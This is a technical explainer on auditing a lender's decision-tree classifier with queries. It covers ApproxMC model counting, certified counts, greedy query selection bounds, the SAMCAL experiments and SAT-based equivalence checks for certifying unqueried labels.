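Before the first answer, the auditor can count the trees by multiplying the number of options for each choice. After it, the choices depend on one another, because whether a leaf may approve depends on which applicants the tests above it send there. Counting the satisfying assignments of a general formula is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether there are any. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) introduced ApproxMC, the first program that could estimate the count for large CNF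 formulas to a chosen tolerance and confidence. Earlier tools for large formulas gave only upper or lower bounds. Huang and Jin use ApproxMC for all their counts.

ApproxMC uses random *parity constraints*. To make one, the program includes each variable with probability 1/2, then flips a coin to decide whether an even or odd number of the included variables must be true. Each satisfying assignment has a 50% chance of meeting the constraint, so with $m$ constraints, the expected number left is the original number divided by $2^m$. The program can therefore count the few assignments left and multiply by $2^m$ to estimate the original number.

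Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, describe the sixth version of the algorithm. Leaving out some refinements, it works as follows:

1. A SAT solver lists satisfying assignments until it runs out or reaches a threshold. If it runs out first, the program returns the exact number.
2. Otherwise the program adds random parity constraints until the number left is below the threshold, lists what is left and multiplies by $2^m$.
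3. It repeats the second step with fresh random constraints and returns the median of the estimates.

We can try this on the 432 trees with a threshold of 72. Real constraints would include about half of the thirteen variables, but shorter ones are easier to follow. Suppose the first requires that an even number of these two statements be true: "the root tests income" and "leaf 1 approves". Whatever the root tests, this fixes the label of leaf 1, so half of the trees, 216, remain. The second requires that an odd number of "the left test uses age", "leaf 2 approves" and "leaf 3 approves" be true, which again leaves half, or 108. The third requires that exactly one of "the root tests income" and "the left test uses age" be true. This holds for 12 of the 27 ways to choose the features, so 48 trees remain. This is below the threshold, so the estimate is $48 \times 8 = 384$.

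If the coin flip had made the third constraint require an even number instead, 60 trees would have remained and the estimate would have been 480. A third constraint that included leaf 4 would have left 54 trees and given the correct answer, 432. The leaf labels are still free at this stage, so most random constraints split the trees evenly. This helps explain why ApproxMC's estimate in Huang and Jin's example is exactly right.

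The estimates stay close to the true count because, for any two different assignments, whether one meets a parity constraint gives no information about whether the other does. This keeps the variance of the number left no larger than its average. If the constraints leave 64 assignments on average, the standard deviation is at most 8. Taking the median of several runs makes large errors rarer. If each run has a one-in-four chance of missing the target range, the median of nine runs misses it less than 5% of the time.

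For a formula with $N$ satisfying assignments, ApproxMC guarantees that its estimate $c$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\epsilon} \le c \le (1+\epsilon)N\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The user chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$ and the failure probability $\delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.8$ and 432 trees, any estimate from 240 to 777 meets the requirement. Higher precision is expensive, because the solver has to find the assignments below the threshold one by one. Lei and colleagues give the standard threshold as

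$$9.84\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^2,$$

which is about 72 for $\epsilon = 0.8$ and about 1,299 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. They also show that better-chosen internal settings make the program 1.65 to 2.46 times faster with the same guarantee.

The results are recognizable because they are a small number times a power of two. At a late stage of their largest experiment, Huang and Jin report 40,894,464 remaining candidates, which is $39 \times 2^{20}$. This could be an estimate from a run in which twenty parity constraints left 39 trees, even though it looks like an exact count.

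Projection also helps the solver by shortening the parity constraints. In the class of depth-four trees over five features, 91 variables describe the tree, so a random parity constraint includes about 46 of them. Over all 1,115 variables, it would include more than 550. According to *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026), making the constraints sparser shortens them further but weakens the bound on the error. The same paper mentions a problem in hardware security that is closely related to the auditor's. Chip designers can lock a circuit so that it works only with a secret key, and counting the keys that agree with a set of observed outputs measures how much of the secret remains unknown.

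### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to each call separately, but choosing questions takes many calls. Before each question, Huang and Jin's procedure estimates two counts for every input not yet asked about, one for each possible label, and after the answer it estimates one more. Their seven-question example with three features therefore takes 78 calls, and a run of 26 questions with five features takes 1,041. If each call had a 5% chance of missing its range, about 52 of the 1,041 could miss. Setting $\delta$ to about 0.00005 per call is enough for a 95% chance that every estimate is within range, because the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. This is practical because the number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Huang and Jin report neither the $\epsilon$ nor the $\delta$ they used, so their intermediate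 counts have no stated margin of error.

A bad estimate can lead the auditor to a poor question, but it can't remove the true tree, because the version space is the set of trees that satisfy the formula, and the formula changes only when an answer arrives. The final count is also more reliable than the earlier ones, because ApproxMC returns exact counts below its threshold. The standard expression for that threshold gives a value above 19 for every $\epsilon$, so a count of one means that the solver found one assignment and established that there was no other. Huang and Jin's alternative stopping test, which checks whether all the survivors are functionally equivalent, also depends on the solver establishing that a formula has no solution.

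The auditor therefore has to trust the solver. Anyone can check an assignment it returns against the clauses, but if it wrongly reports that no others exist, the count will be too low and nothing in the output will reveal the mistake. SAT researchers deal with this by having the solver write a proof that a simpler, separately verified program can check.

ApproxMCCert, one of the existing tools listed in *count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026), applies this idea to approximate counts. Its developers used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to verify once that the algorithm meets its guarantee. This was worth doing because the proof is hard to check by hand. Lei and colleagues note that a key lemma for the sixth version takes five separate case analyses and more than eight pages. A checker then verifies the solver's work on each run. A run that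 passes can still be among the fraction $\delta$ whose estimates fall outside the guaranteed error bounds, and the auditor still has to trust that the parity constraints were random.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) extended this to binarized neural networks, in which each neuron outputs one bit. They certified 86% of the counting problems in their benchmark, compared with 4% for the best earlier method. While building the checker, they found a bug in their own solver.

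Deterministic approximate counting would remove the element of chance. *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* (2023) describes such algorithms, with certificates that show the count is within the promised bounds. But both running the algorithms and checking the certificates require oracles, hypothetical devices that instantly solve problems thought to be harder than SAT, so the result is purely theoretical for now.

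### Exact counts with proofs

An auditor who wants a count with no element of chance and no margin of error can try an exact counter. *Knowledge compilation*, one such method, rewrites the formula as a circuit in which counting is easy. A program then works from the circuit's inputs to its output. When two parts of the circuit must both hold and share no variables, the program multiplies their counts, much as we multiplied the choices for tests and leaves to get 432. When two alternatives can't both hold, it adds their counts, after adjusting for any variables that appear in only one of them.

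The count is right only if the circuit is equivalent to the formula. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) therefore adds a proof of equivalence and a checker verified in Lean, a proof assistant. Fichte and Szeider go further and turn the result into a Lean theorem about the number of satisfying assignments, which they did for 96 of 180 formulas from a 2022 model-counting competition. Nearly all the failures occurred before the final check, when the counter or the proof generator ran out of time or memory. The largest count had 1,681 digits, so the size of the count was not the obstacle.

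Their work also shows why checkers need to be verified. A fast but unverified checker from the earlier project reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates, and changing one line of code fixes the error. The verified checker turned out to depend on two unproved lemmas, which Fichte and Szeider then proved. They still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime.

Proofs of this kind can become very large. To prove that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8 (eight-by-eight grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column), Fichte and Szeider combined 737 certified counts, which required 7.9 terabytes of certificates and about 90 hours of checking. An auditor who wanted a proof for each of the 1,041 counts in a run would have to repeat this kind of work for every count, although the formulas for small trees may be much easier. It would be more practical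 to use approximate counts to choose the questions and produce an exact proof only for the last count.

A certified count of a formula's satisfying assignments is also a count of trees only if the assignments match the trees one to one. Fichte and Szeider call this claim the *encoding lemma*, and the user has to prove it. The lemma would be false for the clauses that Huang and Jin print. After the refusal of 000, an exact counter and a correct checker would certify 972 satisfying assignments, but the auditor would be wrong to report 972 trees.

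Projection gives the right number, but certifying that number requires a different kind of proof. *Certifying Projected Knowledge Compilation* (Bryant, Tan and Heule, 2025) provides one, with a checker verified in another proof assistant, HOL4. Fichte and Szeider point out that this checker guarantees that the circuit and the formula agree on the variables of interest, but does not guarantee any count later computed from the circuit. For small trees, writing the reachability clauses in both directions is probably simpler. Each surviving tree then has exactly one satisfying assignment, so the auditor can prove the encoding lemma and use an ordinary certified count.

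## How is each question chosen, and how fast do the candidates shrink?

Once the auditor can count the surviving trees, it can compare possible questions before asking any of them. For each applicant not yet asked about, some of the survivors approve and the rest refuse. The model's answer will eliminate one of these two groups, but the auditor doesn't know which. Huang and Jin therefore score each applicant by the size of the smaller group, because the question is certain to eliminate at least that many trees. They ask about the applicant with the highest score:

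$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \min\left(|V_x^0|, |V_x^1|\right).$$

Here $V_x^0$ is the set of survivors that refuse applicant $x$, and $V_x^1$ is the set that approve. If 100 trees split 50 to 50, either answer eliminates 50 of them. If they split 90 to 10, the answer may eliminate only 10. The rule is *greedy*, meaning it looks only one question ahead.

Their tool, SAMCAL, applies this rule using two ApproxMC estimates per input instead of exact counts. It stops when one tree remains, or when the count stops falling and a separate check shows all the surviving trees give the same labels.

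### Smaller side, expected reduction and entropy

Other methods score a question by the number of candidates it eliminates on average. If $a$ of $N$ equally likely trees approve an applicant and $b$ refuse, an approval from the model has probability $a/N$ and eliminates $b$ trees, while a refusal has probability $b/N$ and eliminates $a$, so the question eliminates $2ab/N$ trees on average. A third score is the *entropy* of the answer, the average number of bits of information it provides. The entropy is one bit for an even split and close to zero for a very uneven one.

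With two labels and equally likely trees, all three scores rank the questions in the same order. If $p$ is the share of trees on the smaller side, the scores depend on $p$, $2p(1-p)$ and $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, which all increase as $p$ goes from 0 to 1/2. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019) point out in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* that the rankings can differ when there are more than two answers. Suppose a lender can also refer an applicant to a human, and 100 trees remain. One question splits them 50, 50 and 0, and another splits them 52, 24 and 24. The first is better in the worst case, since it never leaves more than 50 trees. The second is better on the other two scores, since it leaves about 39 trees on average instead of 50 and provides 1.48 bits instead of 1.

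The scores can also lead to different questions when some candidates are more likely than others, because some scores count candidates and others add up their probabilities. Rodler (2017), in *On the Discrimination Power and Effective Utilization of Active Learning Measures*, groups together the common scores that always lead to the same question. Rodler finds further differences when a candidate may predict no answer to a question. For example, a theory about why a car won't start may not predict whether its lights work. These further differences don't arise with decision trees, because every tree labels every input.

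Counting trees gives the rules unequal weights, because several trees can express the same rule. With three features and depth two, the 432 trees express only 62 different rules. "Refuse everyone" has 48 trees, "approve anyone with an income" has 18, and 24 of the rules have just one tree each. An auditor who counts trees is in effect treating "refuse everyone" as 48 times as likely as any of those 24 rules, with no particular reason to do so.

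### A run of seven questions

Huang and Jin's worked example uses one of the 24 rules that have a single tree. In the loan example, this rule means the lender approves applicants with savings if they have an income, and applicants without savings if they are over forty. The three digits again stand for income, age and savings.

| Question | Trees that refuse / approve | Model's answer | Trees left |
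|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 216 / 216 | refuse | 216 |
| 111 | 108 / 108 | approve | 108 |
| 001 | 72 / 36 | refuse | 72 |
| 011 | 35 / 37 | refuse | 35 |
| 100 | 17 / 18 | refuse | 17 |
| 101 | 8 / 9 | approve | 9 |
| 010 | 8 / 1 | approve | 1 |

The last column gives the tool's estimates, which all match an exact enumeration of the 432 trees. We can derive the 72 by hand. At that point the model has refused 000 and 001 and approved 111.

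Suppose first that the tree tests savings at the root. Applicants 111 and 001 both have savings, so they go to the same subtree, which must give them different labels. Only a test of income or age can separate them, and either one fixes both leaf labels, so there are two possible subtrees. The other subtree only has to refuse 000. It can test any of the three features, and the leaf that 000 doesn't reach can have either label, so there are six possibilities. A savings root therefore gives $2 \times 6 = 12$ trees.

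If the root tests income, 111 goes to one subtree and the two refused applicants, 000 and 001, go to the other. The subtree that receives 111 has six possibilities, by the same reasoning as before. In the other subtree, a test of income or age sends both applicants to the same leaf and leaves the other leaf's label free, which gives four possibilities. A test of savings fixes both labels and gives one more. That makes $6 \times 5 = 30$ trees. A root that tests age gives another 30, so the total is $12 + 30 + 30 = 72$.

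As early as the third question, the auditor can't halve the candidates. 108 trees remain at that point, and on each of the six unasked inputs, two thirds of them give one label and a third give the other. The last question eliminates eight of the nine remaining trees, which is possible because those eight all express the same rule and the ninth expresses a different one.

The weights matter most at the fifth question. The 35 trees left express four rules: "income" (18 trees), "income and over forty" (8), "income and savings" (8) and the hidden rule (1). The scores for the four unasked inputs are:

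| Input | Trees that refuse / approve | Smaller side | Expected reduction | Entropy (bits) | Rules that refuse / approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 / 18 | 17 | 17.5 | 1.00 | 3 / 1 |
| 101 | 8 / 27 | 8 | 12.3 | 0.78 | 1 / 3 |
| 110 | 8 / 27 | 8 | 12.3 | 0.78 | 1 / 3 |
| 010 | 34 / 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 3 / 1 |

Each input separates one rule from the other three, so an auditor who gave every rule equal weight would have no preference. Weighting each rule by its number of trees puts 100 first and 010 last, because 010 singles out the rule with only one tree. That was the hidden rule, so asking about 010 fifth would have ended the audit after five questions instead of seven. The auditor could not have known this in advance, and the same weighting saves questions when the hidden rule has many trees.

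### How far greedy selection can be from the best plan

A complete audit plan specifies the first question and each later question, depending on the answers so far. The plan is itself a decision tree, with questions as its tests, and researchers call finding the one that needs the fewest questions the *optimal decision tree* problem. This problem is NP-hard in general, so the guarantees compare greedy selection with the best plan without requiring anyone to compute that plan.

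Sanjoy Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004) studies the same rule that SAMCAL uses, with a weight $\pi(h)$ for each rule. If the best plan needs $Q^*$ questions on average, the greedy plan needs at most

$$4\,Q^* \ln\frac{1}{\min_h \pi(h)}.$$

With $N$ equally likely rules, this is $4\ln N$ times the best average.

The proof relies on a question's expected reduction never increasing as the set of candidates shrinks. In the example, the expected reduction for 010 is 216 trees at the start, 48 after two answers and 1.9 after four. An auditor therefore can't expect a question that eliminates few candidates now to eliminate more later. If every available question eliminates few candidates, every plan must be long. So if the best plan averages $Q^*$ questions, some question must eliminate roughly a $1/Q^*$ share of the candidates, and the greedy choice does at least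 as well. Repeatedly eliminating that share leaves about one candidate out of $N$ after $Q^* \ln N$ questions. The full proof is harder because the best plan may need far more than $Q^*$ questions for some of the rules.

Greedy selection can need many more questions than the best plan when the candidates form clusters. A few questions might reveal which cluster contains the hidden rule, and repeated halving would then find it quickly. But if those first questions eliminate few candidates, greedy selection skips them. Dasgupta constructs classes of $N$ equally likely rules for which the best plan needs on the order of $\log N$ questions and greedy selection needs at least on the order of $\log N/\log\log N$ times as many. The gap can be much larger when the rules have unequal weights. In one such class of $2n+1$ rules, the best plan averages fewer than three questions, while greedy selection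 averages at least $n/2$.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) generalizes the argument to any task in which steps bring diminishing returns and each step can depend on earlier results. It originally claimed a logarithmic factor for the average number of steps, but Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017. The revised version squares the logarithm, giving a factor of about $(\ln N+1)^2$ for $N$ equally likely rules. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan, 2022) restored a single logarithm, with a factor of about $4(1+\ln N)$ in this case.

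*Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) then showed that the originally claimed factor was too low. In one problem with four possible steps, greedy selection costs 1.15 times the optimum, although the claimed factor is 1. A computer search found another problem with a ratio of 1.3. These examples also contradict the squared bound for steps with unequal costs, though an auditor's membership queries normally all cost the same. The examples don't affect Dasgupta's result.

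For equally likely rules, Li and colleagues prove a tighter bound, proportional to $\log N/\log Q^*$, so greedy selection is guaranteed to be relatively closer to the best plan when the problem is harder. If even the best plan needs about $\sqrt{N}$ questions, the greedy plan is within a constant factor of it. Unequal weights add the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest weight to the factor. For the 432 trees that ratio is 48, which adds about 3.9, so counting trees instead of rules also weakens the guarantee.

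More elaborate methods don't improve much on this. The algorithm in Szyfelbein (2026), *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, chooses questions in groups that together split the candidates into small enough pieces, even when no single question does. Its cost is less than $3.65\log_2 N$ times the optimum in the worst case and $7.3\log_2 N$ times on average. The second factor is about $10.5\ln N$, larger than Dasgupta's $4\ln N$, but the method also allows questions with different costs. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, prove a factor of $8\ln N$ for arbitrary costs and probabilities, and note that doing better than $\ln N$ is NP-hard in this general setting. For equally likely rules and equal costs, researchers have so far shown hardness only for factors below 4.

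None of these guarantees is useful for classes as small as SAMCAL's. For 432 trees, Dasgupta's factor is about 24, but an auditor can query all eight inputs. For the largest class that Huang and Jin tested, the factor is about 141, but there are only 32 inputs. The bounds become informative when there are far more inputs than the auditor needs to query, as with trees of depth three over 1,000 features. SAMCAL can't handle such a class because it scores every input.

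### What estimated counts do to the guarantee

SAMCAL compares estimated counts, so it may not make the exact greedy choice. It can overestimate one input's score and underestimate another's, and then choose an input whose true score is not the highest. If every estimate is within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the true count, the chosen input's true score is still at least $1/(1+\epsilon)^2$ of the highest. The same bound holds for the expected reduction, because a smaller minority means a larger majority.

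Golovin and Krause call a rule *$\alpha$-approximate* if each of its choices achieves at least $1/\alpha$ of the best expected reduction, and prove that using such a rule multiplies their bounds by at most $\alpha$. With $\epsilon = 0.8$, $\alpha$ is 3.24, so the guarantee allows about three times as many questions. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha$ is 1.21. These values assume that every estimate falls within its range, which requires a small enough failure probability for each call. The loss occurs mostly in the early questions, because ApproxMC's count is exact when few enough trees are left.

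*Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* (Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) addresses the same difficulty for linear classifiers, where the version space is a region whose volume the learner can only estimate. The goal is a factor that depends on the hidden rule's own weight instead of the smallest weight in the class. For "refuse everyone", which accounts for 48 of the 432 trees, this would replace $\ln 432 \approx 6.1$ with $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The paper proves that approximate greedy selection doesn't achieve this in general, but does if the learner stops early and labels the remaining inputs by a majority vote of the survivors. However, a majority vote isn't a certificate, because the outvoted survivors still fit every answer.

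### The experiments

Huang and Jin tested the tool on one randomly generated hidden tree for each combination of three to five features and depths two to four. The table shows the six runs in which the tool could save any questions. "Bits" is the base-2 logarithm of the number of trees at the start.

| Features | Depth | Trees at start | Bits | Inputs | Questions asked | Trees left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
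| 3 | 2 | 432 | 8.8 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,024 | 10 | 16 | 8 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.2 million | 22 | 16 | 12 | 23,552 |
| 5 | 2 | 2,000 | 11 | 32 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 million | 24.3 | 32 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 4 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | 50.8 | 32 | 26 | 40,894,464 |

In the other three combinations, the depth is at least the number of features, so a tree can test every feature on every path and give each input its own label. The class therefore contains every possible rule, and the auditor has to ask about every input, as with the 256 rules for eight applicants.

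SAMCAL found the hidden rule in all six runs, but it saved only a modest number of questions when the trees were deep. For the largest class, which has $2 \times 10^{15}$ trees, SAMCAL used 26 questions, while an auditor could identify the rule with 32 questions and no computation.

Huang and Jin argue that if each question removes about half the trees, the number of questions should be at most about $\log_2 |H|$. This estimate is below the number of inputs in only three of the nine combinations, and for the largest class it is 50.8, more than the number of inputs. It assumes that a question with a nearly even split is always available. Huang and Jin acknowledge that the share eliminated is rarely exactly half and that they prove no worst-case bound on the number of questions. A bound of about $\log_2 |H|$ could not hold for every class, since it fails for the model that approves at most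 one of 1,024 profiles.

### When the count stops falling

Many trees remained at the end of five of the six runs, so SAMCAL needed another stopping criterion. When two successive counts differ by less than one, it makes two copies of the formula, one for each of two surviving trees, and uses a SAT solver to look for an input that the two trees label differently. If none exists, all the surviving trees express the same rule, and SAMCAL returns any one of them. The check took less than a second in every run.

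The tool could have detected this sooner from its own scores. If the survivors disagree about any unasked input, that input has a score of at least one, so the best question is certain to eliminate a tree. When the best score is zero, the survivors agree on everything, and ApproxMC returns exactly zero. SAMCAL instead asks another question and checks whether the count stays the same, so the last question in each of these five runs was probably unnecessary. It can waste more questions when the count is large. Two estimates of the same 40 million trees can easily differ by more than one, and the tool then skips the check.

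The run with four features and depth two shows the drawbacks that this and the estimates can have. In that class, exactly 100 trees express "approve everyone", another 100 express "refuse everyone", and no other rule has more than 28. Since 100 equivalent trees were left at the end, the randomly generated tree must have expressed one of these two rules.

With exact counts, greedy selection can settle this case in six questions: 0000, 1111, 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101. These leave 512, 256, 192, 144, 120 and 100 trees, respectively. SAMCAL asked eight questions. One of the two extra questions probably triggered the check, and an estimation error may explain the other. At the second question, 1111 splits the trees 256 to 256 and an input such as 0111 splits them 240 to 272, a difference too small for ApproxMC to detect reliably.

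Even six questions are more than a proof requires, because five (0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110) cover every combination of values on every pair of features. If the model gives all five the same label, any depth-two tree that matches those answers must give every applicant that label.

### Does the counting itself save questions?

Huang and Jin measure savings only against asking about every input. A simpler auditor could go through the inputs in any order and skip those whose labels already follow from earlier answers. This requires no counting and at most two SAT calls per input, one to check whether any surviving hypothesis approves it and one to check whether any refuses it. Gonen and colleagues call this approach "mellow" and greedy selection "aggressive".

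In the seven-question example, the mellow approach does better, needing six questions if the auditor takes the inputs in numerical order. After 000, 001, 010, 011 and 100, only the hidden rule and "over forty with no savings" remain. They classify 101 differently, and the model's approval of it rules out the second. The auditor never needs to ask about 110 or 111.

Greedy selection can be far better in larger problems, so one example doesn't show that counting is useless. Gonen and colleagues construct sets of inputs for which the mellow approach needs exponentially more labels, and their greedy method also did better in some practical tests. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of SAMCAL's saving comes from choosing good questions and how much from skipping questions whose answers are already known. The experiments also don't show how much the number of questions varies from tree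 to tree, because they use only one hidden tree per combination.

### The cost of scoring every input

In the largest run, the slowest round took about 4,000 seconds (67 minutes) to choose a question on a desktop computer. A round involves at most 64 counts, so each count in that round took at least a minute on average. Later rounds were much faster because fewer trees remained. With four features, the slowest round took a few seconds.

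Each additional feature doubles the number of inputs to score and makes the formula larger. With 20 features, the first round alone needs about 2.1 million counts, which would take 24 days even at one second per count. Huang and Jin suggest running the counts in parallel, with a tenfold speed-up from ten threads, but that only makes up for about three more features.

Golovin and Krause describe a way to avoid much of the rescoring. A question's score can't rise as the set of candidates shrinks, so its last score is an upper limit on its current one. The auditor can rescore questions from the highest old score down and stop once the best new score is at least as high as the next old one. This made selection roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-placement problems. The limits are only approximate when the counts are estimated, and the first round still has to score every question.

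They also suggest estimating the scores from a random sample of candidates. An auditor who could draw 1,000 surviving trees at random could use that same sample to score every input, by counting how many of the trees predict each label. For any one input, the estimated share would usually be within about three percentage points of the true share. This works well when some question splits the trees fairly evenly, but it can't rank questions that each eliminate less than 1% of them.

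Sampling makes each score faster to compute but doesn't reduce the number of inputs. Dasgupta avoids that problem by working with a fixed pool of unlabelled cases. An auditor could draw a few thousand realistic applicants and choose questions only from them, which also avoids asking about implausible combinations of features. The guarantee then compares greedy selection with the best plan for labelling that pool, and the surviving hypotheses may still disagree about applicants outside it. Rodler instead proposes first finding a good way to divide a known set of candidates, then constructing a question that divides them that way. For decision trees, though, many possible divisions correspond to no input.

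All of these methods rely on correct answers. Huang and Jin assume this throughout, and a single wrong label would permanently eliminate the true tree. Li and colleagues describe an existing method for noisy answers that repeats each question until the correct label is clear, which turns a plan that averages $C$ questions into one that needs on the order of $C\log C\log\log C$. This works only if the errors are independent each time, so it doesn't help when a deployed classifier always gives an auditor the same wrong answer, for instance because the company has hard-coded it.

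## What does the count say about inputs that were never asked?

An auditor who runs out of time or queries may have to stop while several trees still fit the answers. The number of trees left can overstate or understate how much is still unknown about the other applicants' labels, because it counts trees rather than labels.

### Many trees, few rules

The 432 trees over income, age and savings express 62 rules. Two of these rules give everyone the same label, and six depend on a single feature.

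An applicant can have any of four combinations of values for a pair of features, so there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to label the combinations. Two of these give everyone the same label and four depend on only one of the features, which leaves ten that depend on both. The three possible pairs therefore give 30 two-feature rules.

A depth-two tree depends on all three features only if it tests one at the root, another on the left and the third on the right. There are three choices for the root, two ways to arrange the other features, and two ways to give each pair of leaves different labels, so there are $3 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 24$ such rules.

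| Kind of rule | Rules | Trees for each rule | Trees in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label for everyone | 2 | 48 | 96 |
| Depends on one feature | 6 | 18 | 108 |
| Singles out one combination of two features | 24 | 8 | 192 |
| Depends on whether two features match | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Depends on all three features | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Total | 62 | – | 432 |

Eight different trees express the rule "Approve applicants who have both an income and savings." If the tree tests income first, the side for applicants without an income must always refuse. That side can test age or savings and refuse at both leaves, or it can test income again and put either label on the leaf that no applicant reaches, which makes four possible trees. Starting with savings gives four more. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) shows two trees for a rule of this kind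 that differ only in which feature comes first.

Such duplicates affect how likely each rule appears. After six answers in Huang and Jin's seven-question example, eight trees express "income and savings" and one expresses the hidden rule. The two rules differ on both remaining applicants, 010 and 110, who are over forty and have no savings. An auditor who treats the nine trees as equally likely gives the hidden rule a probability of 1/9, while one who treats the two rules as equally likely gives it 1/2. Both rules fit all six answers, so the answers can't be used to choose between these figures.

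Giving every tree the same weight also builds in a guess about how the lender treats similar applicants. Suppose two applicants differ in $k$ of the $n$ features, and pick a tree of depth $d$ at random. At each test they stay together unless the test uses one of those $k$ features, so they reach the same leaf with probability $(1-k/n)^d$. If they reach different leaves, their labels match half the time. The probability that the tree gives them the same label is therefore

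$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{k}{n}\right)^d.$$

With 20 features and trees of depth four, this is 91% for two applicants who differ in one feature. That figure comes from how the auditor counts trees, not from any answer to a query, though it may be a reasonable guess about a lender.

Duplicates are just as common among trees that fit real data. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) lists all trees of depth at most three that do nearly as well as the best one on a training set. COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, yielded on average 12,785 trees but only 641 distinct rules. FICO, a credit dataset, yielded 8,086 trees and 752 rules.

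Their method goes through the list and keeps a growing set of inputs that separates all the rules found so far. If a new tree gives the same labels as an earlier one on this set, the program compares the two directly. It either proves them equivalent and drops the new tree, or finds an input on which they differ and adds it to the set. Each tree needs at most one direct comparison. The 2025 method instead reduced every tree to a simplest logical formula. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva, 2025) showed that this can take exponential time, and can wrongly decide whether two trees are equivalent unless certain conditions hold.

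If there are too many trees to list, an auditor can still count rules by projecting the formula onto a set of label variables, one for each possible input. For the three-feature class, this gives 62 rules instead of 432 trees. Huang and Jin's formula probably contains these variables already. Of the 77 variables they report for this class, 13 describe the tree. The other 64 amount to eight for each of the eight inputs, with seven for the nodes the input can reach and one presumably for its label. But the number of label variables doubles with every feature, so 20 features would need more than a million.

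### A large count with nothing left to learn

Huang and Jin's largest run ended with about 41 million trees after 26 of the 32 possible questions. All these trees expressed the same rule, so the answers to the other six questions were already determined. Measured by the base-2 logarithm of the number of trees, though, the auditor was still missing 25.3 bits of information.

Suppose the auditor allows every possible rule on the same 32 inputs, counting each rule once. As with the 256 rules for eight applicants, each answer eliminates exactly half of the remaining candidates. After 26 answers, only $2^6 = 64$ of the $2^{32}$ rules remain, but they include every possible labeling of the six inputs not yet queried.

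After the same number of questions, the auditor with 41 million candidates knows the whole rule, while the auditor with 64 candidates knows only the answers it received. A count that halves with every question therefore does not show that the auditor is learning the rule.

Halving can mislead even when the class is easy to learn. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) gives an example that we can restate for a lender with two branches. Each branch approves applicants whose credit score is above its own cut-off. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of the applicants go to each branch. At the start, each cut-off could be anywhere in that range.

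The surviving pairs of cut-offs form a rectangle, where each side is the interval that still contains one branch's cut-off. A question about the middle of either side halves the rectangle's area. If the sides have lengths $w_1$ and $w_2$, a pair picked at random from the rectangle mislabels a share $(w_1+w_2)/6$ of applicants on average.

Suppose the auditor asks 20 questions, all about the first branch. The area falls to about a millionth of its original size, but the second cut-off could still be anywhere, so the random pair is wrong about one applicant in six. If the auditor instead asks ten questions about each branch, the area falls by the same factor, but the random pair is wrong about only one applicant in 3,072. Both plans halve the area with every question, so a selection rule that looks only at the size of the version space ranks them equally. Freund and colleagues trace the problem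 to such a rule ignoring how common different inputs are.

### Searching for a disagreement

SAMCAL's equivalence check is a better stopping test than the count. It gives a SAT solver the formula

$$V(h_1) \land V(h_2) \land h_1(x) \neq h_2(x),$$

where $V(h)$ means that tree $h$ fits every answer. Besides the two copies of the tree formula, the solver receives $n$ new variables for the features of an unknown applicant $x$. In the clauses for an ordinary query the applicant's features are fixed, but here the solver chooses them, so each clause that traces the path of $x$ needs an extra literal for whether $x$ has the feature being tested. The last clauses require the first tree to approve $x$ and the second to refuse.

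If the formula has a solution, it gives the auditor an applicant and two trees that classify that applicant differently. In the seven-question example, the solver would return 010 or 110 after the sixth answer. Asking about this applicant will eliminate one of the two trees, which Rodler treats as the minimum requirement for any question.

If the formula has no solution, the rule is fully determined, even if 41 million trees remain. The list of answers, the assumed hypothesis class and the solver's proof that no solution exists then together certify the label of every applicant not asked about.

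The formula also stays small when there are too many inputs to list. For 20 features, depth four and 100 answers, it has about 7,000 variables, while there are 1,048,576 inputs. The solver may still take a long time, because the problem is hard in the worst case. Huang and Jin's fast checks involved at most 32 inputs. An auditor could run the check after every answer, ask about whichever applicant the solver returns, and reach the same certificate without counting, though this might take more questions.

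Extra clauses can limit the search to certain applicants. For example, if the solver finds no disagreement about applicants over forty, the auditor can certify that group's labels even while others are still in dispute. Extra clauses are also needed to exclude impossible applicants. If the features include "under 30" and "under 40", the solver may otherwise return someone who is under 30 but not under 40, and the auditor would waste effort trying to resolve that disagreement.

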